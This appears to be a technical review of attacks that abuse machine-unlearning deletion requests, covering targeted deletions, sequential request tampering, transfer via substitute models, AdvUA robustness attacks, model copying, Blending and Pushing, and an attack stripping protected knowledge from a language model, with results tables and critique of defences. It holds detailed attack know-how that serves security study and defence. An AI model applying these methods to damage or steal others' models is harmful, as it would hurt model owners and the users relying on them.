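Zhao and colleagues tested targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and on Diabetes, a dataset of 70,692 health survey responses with 21 features each. They attacked SISA, the first-order and second-order updates, and two other unlearning methods. Unrolling SGD takes the forget set's gradients at the model's initial weights and adds them back to the final weights. Amnesiac unlearning records the training steps that used sensitive data and reverses them. The table gives the attack success rate for chosen and random deletions, averaged over ten runs.

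| Unlearning method | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, chosen | Diabetes, random | Diabetes, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Second-order | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Unrolling SGD | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Amnesiac | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| SISA | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

Chosen deletions succeeded in 67% to 82% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 74% to 100% on Diabetes. SISA was the hardest method to attack on both datasets. On Diabetes, nearly half of the random deletions against SISA also produced the attacker's label, so choosing the examples raised the success rate by only 27 percentage points, compared with at least 90 for the approximate methods. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the high random rate. Retraining involves new random choices, which might change the label of a borderline example whatever the owner deletes.

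Deletions chosen to attack one test example also affected others. Zhao and colleagues took the deletions from successful attacks on single examples and applied them to groups of up to 50 test examples that the network represented similarly. For groups of 50, the targeted success rate was still 1.0 on Diabetes and 0.85 on CIFAR-10. Rates were lower for randomly selected groups, though they still call those results impressive. An attacker who wants a single wrong prediction may therefore cause many others, which an owner who checks accuracy after each batch of deletions might notice.

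Deletions also did more damage when the clusters of similar examples were small, presumably because fewer similar examples remained to compensate for the loss. Sometimes the attacker does not need to optimise the choice of examples. Zhao and colleagues deleted randomly chosen white people's records from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in which white people were the minority, and the gap in the model's treatment of black and white defendants widened.

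### Tampering with a stream of requests

In the static attack, the attacker submits all the deletions at once. In the sequential attack, the owner updates the model after each deletion request, and the attacker tampers with requests as they arrive.

If a request adds or modifies an example, the attacker can make small changes to the new or replacement data. If a request deletes an example, the attacker can turn the deletion into a modification, so that the owner replaces the example with a slightly altered copy. The model then still learns from data that a user wanted erased, which violates the user's privacy and damages the model.

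Zhao and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. At step $t$, the attacker sees the current parameters $\theta_t$ and the incoming request, and decides whether and how to tamper with the request. The owner then updates the model, and the next request arrives at random. The attacker cannot return to a request after letting it through.

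The aim is to bring the model close to a harmful target model $\theta_{\text{tar}}$ while tampering as rarely as possible:

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\,\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_{\text{tar}}\|\right] + \sum_t k_t.$$

The variable $k_t$ is 1 if the attacker tampers at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to later steps. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that outputs a proposed change to each request and a probability of making it. The attacker tampers if the probability is at least 0.5.

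The attacker does not know which requests will come next, so it estimates their distribution from those seen so far. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for losses with well-behaved curvature, planning with this estimate instead of the true distribution weakens the attack by an amount at most proportional to the estimate's error.

The attack was tested on streams of 300 requests, using synthetic data, census records and handwritten 1s and 7s. The target models came from static attacks. During the attack, the victim's parameters moved steadily towards the target, but they did not when the attacker added random noise to the requests. The attacker could leave many requests unchanged and still achieve a comparable result. These experiments measured the distance between parameters, not how many test examples the model got wrong.

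The sequential attacker needs no training data but has to see the model's parameters after every update and intercept other people's requests. Anyone with this much access to the owner's systems may have easier ways to damage the model.

### Using a substitute model

The static attack can also work without prior knowledge of the trained model. The black-box attacker runs the white-box calculation on one or more substitute models and sends the resulting deletion requests to the owner of the real model. The attack transfers if these requests also cause the intended error in the real model.

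In the six-point example, the attack transfers if the target is a nearest-mean classifier, which assigns a point to the class with the closer average. Class A has an average of 2 and class B an average of 10, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 6, and the test point at 6.4 receives the label B. An attacker with a nearest-neighbour substitute deletes 8, the only single deletion that works on the substitute. This raises the average of class B to 11 and moves the boundary to 6.5, so the target now labels the test point A.

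Now suppose the roles are reversed, with a nearest-mean substitute and a nearest-neighbour target. On the substitute, deleting 0 works as well as deleting 8, because it raises the average of class A to 3 and so also moves the boundary to 6.5. The attacker has no reason to prefer either deletion, but deleting 0 fails on the target, because 8 is still the closest training point to the test point. An attack can therefore transfer from one classifier to the other but fail in the reverse direction.

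Training both substitutes would solve the problem here, because 8 is the only single deletion that works on both. An attacker who can make a second request could also ask for both deletions.

Zhao and colleagues tested transfer between three neural network architectures for images, using untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Substitute | Target: ResNet-18 | Target: VGG-16 | Target: MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
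| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

With mismatched architectures, the success rate ranged from 68% to 100%, and some pairs were clearly asymmetric. For example, deletions chosen on MobileNetV2 succeeded in 98% of attempts against ResNet-18, but deletions chosen on ResNet-18 succeeded in only 75% of attempts against MobileNetV2.

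In a second test, with targeted attacks on the Diabetes dataset, the attacker assumed the wrong unlearning method. Deletions chosen for the first-order update succeeded in 88% of attempts against the second-order update. Success rates for the other mismatched pairs, drawn from these two methods and unrolling SGD, ranged from 94% to 100%. Assuming the wrong method therefore had little effect on the attacker's success, at least among these three methods, which all use gradients.

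The black-box results on CIFAR-10 look better than the white-box results of 0.67 to 0.82, but they aren't directly comparable because the white-box attacker needed one particular wrong label, while the black-box attacker accepted any of nine. Comparing matched and mismatched pairs within the same test is a fairer way to judge how much using a substitute weakens the attack. In that comparison, the wrong architecture lowered the success rate by up to 32 percentage points and the wrong unlearning method by up to 12.

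Neither black-box test includes random deletions for comparison. Chance probably does not explain the results on Diabetes, where random deletions reached at most 0.06 in the white-box test of the same three methods. The untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 are harder to judge, because some test examples may lie so close to a decision boundary that many different deletions would change their predicted labels.

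Qian and colleagues tested the earlier attack with altered images in a targeted black-box setting on CIFAR-10. With 8% of the training images altered, success rates were 71% to 85% when the architectures matched and 43% to 93% when they did not. Requests designed on VGG-16 succeeded in 93% of attempts against MobileNetV2, compared with 85% for requests designed on MobileNetV2 itself. Requests designed on MobileNetV2 succeeded in only 43% of attempts against VGG-16. They suspect that their MobileNetV2 was less well trained than the other networks. MobileNetV2 was the easiest target in this test but the hardest in the deletion test, so architecture alone does not reliably indicate how vulnerable a model is.

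### Why attacks transfer

Zhao and colleagues attribute transfer to the models having similar decision boundaries after the same deletions. This is plausible, but it does not explain why transfer should work better in one direction. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a more detailed account for attacks that alter test inputs or plant training data.

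Their black-box attacker has no access to the target's training data or type of classifier and cannot query it, but can collect similar data and train a substitute. Consider an attacker who changes a test input by a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that most increases the substitute's loss. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the substitute's loss with respect to the input, and $g$ the target's gradient. For small changes, the target's loss increases by about

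$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos(\hat g, g).$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, which is the white-box case, and 0 when they are at right angles. A substitute with a cosine of 0.5 therefore produces about half the increase a white-box attacker would achieve. The length $\|g\|$ measures how sensitive the target is to any change and does not depend on the substitute.

The substitute's stability also matters, because if its loss changes a lot when the attacker trains it on a different sample of data, an attack may exploit a peculiarity of that one model. Demontis and colleagues find that simpler and more strongly regularised models usually make better substitutes because they tend to vary less. Their experiments with several kinds of classifier support this explanation. In a test with handwritten 8s and 9s, they trained the targets on 5,900 images and the substitutes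 on another 5,900, so the results do not depend on shared training examples.

Reasoning similar to that of Demontis and colleagues applies to deletion, although they do not study it. In the static attack, each example in the pool has a score that predicts how deleting it would change the attacker's loss. The score is a product of gradients and inverse curvature. The attacker calculates the scores on the substitute, but the damage depends on the scores for the target. An attack transfers when the examples that look most useful on the substitute are also useful on the target. The attacker does not need to predict the exact scores, because a deletion request contains only a list of examples.

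This account also suggests reasons for the asymmetry. The target's sensitivity and the substitute's stability can both differ when the models switch roles. Alignment cannot explain the asymmetry, because the angle between two gradients is the same whichever model is the substitute. Deletions chosen on either of the other networks almost always succeeded against ResNet-18, which would fit ResNet-18 being more sensitive, although Zhao and colleagues did not measure its sensitivity. Another reason, from the six-point example, is that several deletions may work on the substitute when only one of them works on the target.

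### Later tests of transfer

Two later studies tested whether deletion requests transfer when the attacker has a different goal. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, tried to distort a classifier's confidence without changing the labels it predicts. An owner who only checks for wrong labels would miss this attack. The attacker maximises a cosine much like the one above, choosing deletions whose combined update points as closely as possible in the direction that serves the attack.

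On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 10 percentage points. Random deletions didn't change this gap, but chosen deletions increased it to about 34 points. Qian and colleagues report that the attack transferred to other architectures in the black-box tests. Deletions chosen for the first-order update also worked against five other unlearning methods, including SISA.

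In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who wants a language model to lose its knowledge of a person, a medical concept or another protected subject. The attacker asks the model's owner to remove different subjects that have similar internal representations. A white-box attacker reads these representations from the target model, while a black-box attacker uses a substitute from the same model family.

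The target was Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. Another language model graded its answers from 0 to 1. With gradient ascent as the unlearning method, white-box requests lowered the grades for medical concepts by 0.242, and requests chosen using a larger substitute model, Qwen-2.5-14B, lowered them by 0.253. Requests from this substitute also lowered grades slightly more for general facts (0.160 against 0.145), but less for knowledge about social groups (0.243 against 0.276). Requests from a smaller substitute with three billion parameters had less effect, lowering grades by 0.090 to 0.168 across all the tests.

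Li and colleagues also compared their white-box attack with random deletion requests of the same size. The chosen requests lowered the grades for the attacked subjects by an average of 0.331, compared with 0.052 for the random ones, so the choice of requests caused most of the damage. The black-box test, however, is less demanding than a test across unrelated models, because it used models from the same family, which have much in common. The attacker would need access to a model closely related to the target.

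### What the attacker still needs

A substitute model lets an attacker work without knowledge of the target model, but it does not give the attacker any training examples to delete. An owner who checks deletion requests would accept them only for examples that the attacker contributed or otherwise has a right to delete.

In the six-point example, suppose the attacker can delete only 2, 4, 10 and 12. No combination of these deletions works on either classifier, because the nearest-neighbour classifier still has the 8 and the boundary of the nearest-mean classifier never moves above 6. Even an attacker who knew everything about the model would fail. But an attacker who could delete the 8 would succeed on both classifiers without knowing which one the owner uses.

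The attacker may also need many examples. In one test on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% to 5% of the training data, all from the class under attack, and success increased with the number of deletions. If the percentages refer to the whole training set, the largest request covered 2,500 images, or half of that class. Few ordinary users contribute that much data, so the attacker might be a company that supplied part of the dataset, or someone who controls many accounts.

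The examples' position relative to the victim also matters. In their 2025 study of confidence, Qian and colleagues let the attacker choose from the training examples most similar to each victim. An attacker who knows the victim before training could try to contribute similar examples, but an ordinary user would have them only by luck.

The attacker also needs data to train the substitute. In the main text of their 2023 NeurIPS paper, Zhao and colleagues do not say which data they used. If they trained the substitutes on the same images as the target, the attacker had all of the target's training data but no knowledge of the model itself. Separate images were enough for the grey-box attacker of Marchant and colleagues, but only against logistic regression. Training the substitute on separate data, as Demontis and colleagues did, would show how well an attacker's choice of deletions transfers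 to a deep network when the attacker has only similar data.

A suitable pool is easier to obtain in some systems, such as federated learning, where several participants train a shared model while keeping their data to themselves, so each has a pool of its own. *FedMUA* (2025) applies malicious deletion requests to this setting. Shafi K.P. and colleagues report that requests aimed at influential training examples led to wrong predictions for chosen users, while predictions for other users remained accurate.

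In the language-model attack, the attacker need not have contributed any data, because deletion requests specify subjects rather than training examples. Li and colleagues varied the number of subjects the owner would agree to remove. They found suitable requests against 273 medical concepts when 10,000 subjects were eligible, and against 1,069 concepts when 100,000 were eligible. A larger pool mainly increased the number of concepts the attacker could damage, and the damage to each concept did not grow without limit.

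## Deleting examples to weaken robustness and to copy a model

The deletions in the previous section caused errors on unaltered test inputs. If the attacker can also alter the input, the deletions only have to make the model easier to fool. *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2024) presents such an attack, the Adversarial Unlearning Attack (AdvUA). The attacker requests the deletion of genuine training examples, waits for the owner to unlearn them, and then submits a slightly altered input. The same method of choosing deletions can help an attacker copy a model.

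### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. For images, researchers usually limit how much each pixel can change, and most AdvUA tests allow a change of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. A classifier is robust at an input if no permitted change alters the label it assigns.

The simplest way to make an adversarial example is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

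$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y,\theta)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel up or down by the full permitted amount $\varepsilon$, whichever increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one. The Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack searches for the change with a more elaborate optimisation.

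In adversarial training, the owner attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,\,y,\,\theta).$$

Zhao and colleagues call adversarial training the most effective defence against adversarial examples, but they found that it makes a model more sensitive to deletion. When they randomly deleted 2% to 10% of the training images from SVHN and CIFAR-10, adversarially trained models became substantially easier to fool, while undefended models were less affected. They attribute this to adversarial training's heavy reliance on the training data for its protection.

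They also prove that, for a simple two-class problem with normally distributed data, a much smaller training set very probably leads to more errors on altered inputs. The theorem requires the two training sets to differ in size by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so it offers little support for an attack that removes 100 images from 50,000. With so few deletions, the attacker has to concentrate them around the victim input.

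### Choosing which neighbours to delete

The six training points from the previous section (class A at 0, 2 and 4, class B at 8, 10 and 12) show how this works with a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose boundary is at 6. The attacker targets a test point at 9, which belongs to class B, and can move it by up to 2.5. Moving it to 6.5 does not change its label, because 8 is still the closest training point. If the owner deletes 8, the boundary moves to 7. The classifier still labels the unaltered point at 9 as B, but it now labels the altered point at 6.5 as A.

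The victim's two closest neighbours, 8 and 10, are equally far away, but deleting 10 instead of 8 would achieve nothing, because only 8 lies on the side towards which the attacker wants to move the victim. AdvUA therefore selects deletions both to leave the victim in a sparsely populated region and to remove neighbours that lie in the direction of the attack on the input.

The attacker measures both in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers $h(x)$ that the network computes from an input just before it assigns a label. Let $r_i$ be the distance between the representations of the victim and its $i$-th neighbour, and $r_{\max}$ the largest of these distances among the $K$ nearest neighbours. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the sparsity score is

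$$S_v = \lambda_1\left(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{r_{\max}}{r_i}\right)^{-1} + \frac{1-\lambda_1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i^2.$$

The first term is large when almost all the neighbours are near the outer edge of the group, which leaves the space around the victim empty. The second is the average squared distance, and $\lambda_1$ sets the balance between them. For four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the unweighted first term is 1.69 and the average squared distance is 7.5. If the attacker deletes the two closest and the next two are at 5 and 6, the values rise to 3.12 and 21.5. The score includes the second term because doubling every distance would leave the first unchanged.

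For the direction, the attacker calculates a cosine for each neighbour:

$$a_i = \cos\big(h(x_i)-h(x_v),\;\nabla_h\,\ell(x_v,y_v)\big).$$

It is 1 if the neighbour lies exactly where the loss on the victim rises fastest, and −1 if it lies on the opposite side. The attacker looks for the deletions that maximise

$$\sum_v\Big(S_v-\frac{\lambda_2}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}a_i\Big),$$

where $\lambda_2$ sets the weight of the second criterion. The minus sign rewards deletions that leave few neighbours in the direction of the attack. Zhao and colleagues search for them greedily or, as in their earlier attack, by letting the yes-or-no choices take intermediate values.

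Neither criterion uses the neighbours' labels. In the six-point example, deleting 4 would move the boundary down to 5 and protect the victim, although 4 also lies in the direction of the attack. The method probably works because most of a correctly classified input's closest neighbours belong to its own class.

### Success with full knowledge of the model

The white-box attacker knows the trained model's parameters and, in the main tests, can request the deletion of any training example. The scores depend on the model after unlearning, so the attacker must also be able to simulate the owner's unlearning method.

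Zhao and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using the first-order update for unlearning. They chose victim images that the model classified correctly and that the attacker could not turn into adversarial examples before the deletions. The success rate therefore applies only to such images.

After 100 deletions per victim, the attack succeeded in about 88% of attempts on CIFAR-10 with both FGSM and PGD, and in 90% on SVHN with CW. Random deletion of the same number of examples performed poorly. A nearest-neighbour baseline, which deletes the examples closest to the victim in raw pixels, did slightly better but still much worse than AdvUA. Because AdvUA compares internal representations instead, its advantage may come partly from a better measure of similarity and not only from its second criterion.

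Zhao and colleagues chose a separate set of 100 images to delete for each victim. Each set is 0.2% of CIFAR-10's training data, but if the sets did not overlap, attacking 50 victims would take 5,000 deletions, or 10% of the data. Victims that already lay in sparse regions were easier to attack.

The first-order update may cause some of the damage. It raises the loss on the deleted examples, and because these resemble the victim, it probably raises the loss on the victim too. A model retrained without the same images might be less vulnerable. But against SISA, which retrains the affected shards instead, AdvUA still succeeded in about 66% of attempts using CW on CIFAR-10 after 50 deletions per victim, so exact unlearning does not prevent the attack. That test had no random deletions for comparison, so some of the successes may be due to the randomness of retraining.

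### The black-box test on ImageNet

The black-box attacker uses a substitute model to choose which training examples to delete, unlearns them from that model, and then uses it to create adversarial images. The attacker then sends the deletion requests and the adversarial images to the real model. The attack succeeds only if both the deletions and the images transfer from the substitute to the real model.

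Zhao and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the substitute and two other networks as targets, all trained on ImageNet without defence. The table gives the success rate of FGSM, with standard errors over ten trials.

| Target | No deletions | 10 deletions | 20 deletions | 30 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 63.0% ± 4.7 | 88.0% ± 2.9 | 88.0% ± 2.9 | 92.0% ± 2.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 61.0% ± 6.9 | 88.0% ± 2.9 | 90.0% ± 1.5 | 96.0% ± 1.6 |

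Most of the improvement came from the first ten deletions. After 30, the success rate had risen by 29 percentage points on VGG-19 and 35 on DenseNet-121. The attacker already succeeded in more than 60% of attempts without any deletions, so these figures do not show how well a black-box attacker would do against an adversarially trained model.

The tests with deletions differ from the one without in both the target, which has unlearned some examples, and the altered images, which the attacker has made on a substitute that has unlearned the same examples. Sending these altered images to an unchanged target would show how much the deletions in the target contribute, and a test with random deletions would show how much the choice of examples matters. Zhao and colleagues report neither test for this experiment. Retraining without 30 of the more than one million images in ImageNet's standard training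 set would probably change a network very little, so the result may depend heavily on the first-order update.

### Deleting data to copy a model

Deletion can also help an attacker who knows little about a model learn more about it. In model stealing, the attacker submits many inputs to a model, records its predictions, and trains a copy on the input-prediction pairs. Inputs near a decision boundary are the most useful because they show where the boundary runs, but they are hard to find.

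In the six-point example, a query at 6.8 returns B at first and A after the owner deletes 8. The attacker needs both answers to learn that the boundary has moved past this point. Zhao and colleagues give a similar but less specific explanation. They delete training examples near the attacker's queries, especially close to the boundary, and argue that the queries then provide more information for training the copy. The attacker starts with a rough copy of the model, because an attacker who had the real parameters would not need to copy it.

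They tested this on Iris, a dataset of four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The target was a small neural network, the queries were synthetic, and the owner used the first-order update. The table gives the copy's accuracy on test data.

| Queries | Queries alone | Queries and deletions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.24% ± 6.17 | 85.71% ± 4.92 | 40.5 |
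| 200 | 56.19% ± 9.85 | 88.57% ± 2.41 | 32.4 |
| 300 | 85.56% ± 2.81 | 90.00% ± 2.85 | 4.4 |
| 400 | 86.11% ± 5.74 | 92.22% ± 1.41 | 6.1 |

With deletions, 100 queries copied the model about as well as 300 queries without them. The gains at 100 and 200 queries are several times their standard errors, but those at 300 and 400 are about as large as their errors. If the owner kept a fifth of the flowers for testing, each test flower would count for 3.3 percentage points, so the last two gains would amount to one or two flowers.

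The experiment is too small to support strong conclusions about stealing a large model. Iris has only four input features, while a network for photographs has thousands and a much larger decision boundary for the attacker to map. Without deletions, the copy made from 100 queries was only moderately better than guessing among three species, so there was a lot of room for deletions to improve it.

The attacker also needs access to training examples to request their deletion. Someone who contributed those examples would normally know their labels and could train a classifier on them without querying the target. On a dataset as easy as Iris, a few dozen labelled flowers might be enough to train an accurate classifier. Comparing the attack with this classifier would show whether the deletions add anything beyond the data the attacker already has.

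Test accuracy is also an incomplete measure of theft, because two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. An attacker who wants to use the copy to design further attacks on the target needs the two models to agree, including on unusual inputs. Deletions make this agreement harder to achieve because they change the target while the attacker is copying it.

### Later tests and possible defences

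No independent replication of AdvUA appears to exist. A thesis by Zhao (2025) with the same title presents the same attack. In a 2025 survey of 32 papers on unlearning and security, Shafi K.P. and colleagues list only four on adversarial attacks. Most evaluations of unlearning methods would also miss the problem because they choose the forget set at random, as *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out.

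Some recent studies have measured robustness after unlearning, but in these studies no attacker chooses the deletions. In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026), the owner removes a whole class. Several approximate methods then do worse than a retrained network under FGSM and PGD attacks on images of the remaining classes. The retrained network was also trained without the removed class, so the difference must come from how these methods edit the parameters.

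*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) suggests that the original training also affects robustness after unlearning. It compares ordinary networks with ones trained for much longer, until they generalise better. After unlearning by gradient ascent on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network correctly classified 14.3% of images that FGSM had altered by up to 5% of the brightness range, and the longer-trained one 20.1%. The comparison omits accuracy on altered images before unlearning, so it cannot show how much robustness the deletions removed.

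*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends malicious deletion to language models that write out their reasoning. Its main attack makes the model give wrong final answers with convincing but misleading reasoning. The paper also tests an adversarial unlearning attack.

To detect suspicious requests in federated learning, *FedMUA* proposes flagging those whose gradient updates are in the largest quarter and multiplying those updates by a factor such as 0.1 or 0.5. This rule always flags some requests, even if every user is honest, and shrinking an honest user's update leaves part of the data's influence in the model. The rule might also miss AdvUA, which selects examples by their closeness to the victim rather than by gradient size.

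A certificate of unlearning would not help either, because even a retrained model lacks the same neighbouring examples. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) add that such guarantees do not naturally extend to a model's outputs on adversarially altered inputs.

The defence that best fits AdvUA is to replace the examples the attacker deletes. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) describes a method called healing, which keeps some training examples in reserve. For each deleted example, it adds the most similar reserve example to the data and trains the model a little further. Against AdvUA, these replacements could refill the region around the victim.

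In their CIFAR-10 test, they held back 30% of the training data as the reserve and deleted 25 images of deer. An approximate Hessian-based update lowered accuracy to about 80%, compared with 91.0% for a retrained model. Accuracy recovered most, to 91.2%, after three more passes over the remaining training data without any spares. Across three datasets and two unlearning methods, however, adding similar spares gave the best final accuracy in four of six cases, usually by a small margin.

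Jasiorski and colleagues measured only accuracy on unaltered images, so they do not show whether healing restores robustness. Keeping a reserve also leaves the owner with less training data from the start, and adversarial training relies heavily on data. Jasiorski and colleagues also note that in practice an attacker's deletion requests would arrive mixed with those of honest users, which might strengthen or disrupt an attack. For AdvUA, honest deletions would change the neighbourhood that the attacker had calculated, and neither study tests how well the attack works after such changes.

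## Altered deletion requests sent to an online prediction service

In a paper at the 2024 NDSS security conference, Hu and colleagues examined how much damage a customer of an online prediction service can do by slightly altering the images in a deletion request. Such a customer sees the real model's predictions, unlike the black-box attackers who chose deletions on a substitute model.

### The hosted service

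In this setting, a developer trains a model and hands it to a company that runs it on a server and sells its predictions. People who contributed training data can use the service like any other customer, and can request deletion by uploading the examples they want the model to unlearn. The server has a test set but no training data, so it can't retrain the model or compare an upload with the original. It needs an unlearning method that works from the upload alone.

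The attacker is a contributor with the same black-box access as an ordinary customer, which here includes all the class probabilities for any image they submit. Hu and colleagues let the attacker alter up to half of the training images in one class. This meant 2,000 images in CIFAR-10 and 200 each in CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and STL-10 (ten classes of larger photographs).

The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls these attacks direct because they need no preparation before training. A contributor who gave honest data can decide to attack after the model is online.

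### Over-unlearning

Hu and colleagues call the damage over-unlearning: the model loses more than the request should remove, because the uploaded examples carry extra information. They define it by comparison with an honest request. Let $a_h$ be the model's accuracy on a class after it unlearns the genuine examples, and $a_m$ its accuracy after it unlearns altered versions of the same examples by the same method. Over-unlearning occurs if

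$$a_m < a_h.$$

If an honest deletion lowers a classifier's accuracy on dogs from 90% to 88%, and an altered request lowers it to 80% instead, the alterations account for eight of the ten points lost. The definition compares the altered request with the honest one, not with a retrained model, so it doesn't count any damage the honest request does beyond what retraining would cause.

Over-unlearning can affect the class of the uploaded images, other classes, or both. Hu and colleagues propose two strategies, Blending and Pushing, that target different classes.

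### Blending

Blending mixes each image $x$ in the request with an image $x_b$ from a class the attacker wants to damage:

$$x' = (1-r)\,x + r\,x_b.$$

The blending ratio $r$ is the added image's share of the blended image. The published formula applies the ratio to the original image, but in the experiments a higher ratio means more of the other class. An attacker could, for example, blend cats into airplane photographs and ask the server to unlearn the results. The attacker submits each blended image to the service and labels it with the predicted class, so that the label will not look wrong to the server.

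Blending needs images from another class, and one query per image to obtain the label. The attacker does not need to see probabilities.

### Pushing

Pushing alters an image until it is close to the model's decision boundary. Pushing-I stops just before the predicted label changes, and Pushing-II stops just after. The attacker needs no images from other classes.

The method comes from the Carlini and Wagner attack. To move an image towards a wrong label $t$, the attacker minimises

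$$\|x'-x\|^2 + c\,\max\Big\{\max_{i\neq t}\ln p_i(x')-\ln p_t(x'),\,-k\Big\},$$

where $p_i(x')$ is the probability the service returns for class $i$. The first term keeps the alteration small. The second decreases as the wrong label gains on its closest rival, the constant $c$ balances the two terms, and $k$ limits how far past the boundary the attacker gains anything. The attacker cannot calculate the gradient without the parameters, so they estimate it by changing one pixel value at a time and querying the service again. This technique comes from *ZOO* (2017), which uses it to attack models without training a substitute.

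The estimates require the service to return probabilities. A tiny change to one pixel rarely changes the predicted label, so labels alone would give the attacker almost nothing to measure.

Hu and colleagues argue that images near the decision boundary are more informative because the model is unsure about them. The gradient gives a more concrete explanation. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the labelled class's score is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. Its magnitude is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, so the uncertain image can move the parameters much further in a first-order update. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) also describes examples near the boundary as having much larger gradients than others.

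### Accuracy after altered requests

In the main tests, the server used the first-order update of Warnecke and colleagues to replace each uploaded image with random noise. The model was a small VGG-type network. The table gives its accuracy on all classes after it unlearned 10% or 50% of the training images in one class, which was apples for CIFAR-100 and airplanes for the other datasets.

| Dataset and share deleted | Before | Honest request | Blending | Pushing-I | Pushing-II |
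|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 79.8% | 79.3% | 73.2% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 79.8% | 78.7% | 65.0% | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 50.9% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 51.1% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| STL-10, 10% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| STL-10, 50% | 56.6% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 32.8% |

Pushing mainly lowered accuracy on the class of the uploaded images. On CIFAR-10, an honest request to delete 400 airplanes lowered accuracy on airplanes from 87.8% to 81.7%, while Pushing with the same 400 images lowered it to about 29.5%. With 2,000 images, accuracy on airplanes was 70.8% after an honest request and about 2% after Pushing. In this larger test, the loss on airplanes accounts for about seven of the twelve points of overall accuracy that Pushing removed, so the other nine classes must have lost about six points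 each on average.

The attacker can partly control which wrong label the model gives. Hu and colleagues pushed all 2,000 airplane images towards cats and tracked the 878 test airplanes the model classified correctly before the deletion. The model labelled 378 of them as cats after Pushing-I and 247 after Pushing-II, compared with five after an honest request. With 400 pushed images, the model labelled only 20 to 25 as cats and still classified more than half of the test airplanes correctly.

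Hu and colleagues conclude that Blending works only on simple tasks, but they base this on accuracy in the class they blended in. Blending cat images into 2,000 airplane images lowered accuracy on cats by 2.8 points at a ratio of 0.3 and by 8.1 points at 0.5. Blending in birds, horses or ships at a ratio of 0.3 lowered accuracy on those classes by at most 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100 and STL-10, they saw no loss in the blended-in class.

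On CIFAR-10, however, Blending reduced overall accuracy slightly more than Pushing did. The loss on cats accounts for less than one of the 13.7 points lost with 2,000 images, and even mislabelling every airplane would add only about seven. These overall figures are hard to reconcile with the tiny losses on birds, horses and ships, for which Hu and colleagues do not state the ratio they used. If the overall figures are correct, Blending mainly harms classes the attacker did not target, perhaps because the model is also unsure about blended images. The paper does not include a test with images altered by random noise, which would show whether the position of the boundary matters.

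The damage from Pushing varied with the model and the class. With 400 images from CIFAR-10, it lowered a ResNet model's overall accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and requests to delete images of birds, horses or ships lowered the VGG model's by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that more accurate models may be more vulnerable, since the VGG model was more accurate than the ResNet. But in their test of model depth, a deeper and less accurate VGG model lost more accuracy than the standard one.

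The unlearning method also mattered. When the server instead fine-tuned the model on the uploaded images with random wrong labels, Pushing never reduced accuracy by more than about three points compared with an honest request. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the random labels, which disrupt the information the attacker added. They also point out that this method can leave traces of the deleted data in the parameters, so an owner who chose it to resist the attack might make deletion less effective.

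### The price of seeing only predictions

Hu and colleagues do not report how many queries Pushing needs. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2020) measured an average of 208,384 queries per CIFAR-10 image for the ZOO method. At that rate, an attacker would need about 83 million queries for 400 images and 417 million for 2,000. Pushing could need far fewer, because it can stop as soon as the label changes, while the ZOO count includes further rounds that shrink the alteration after that point.

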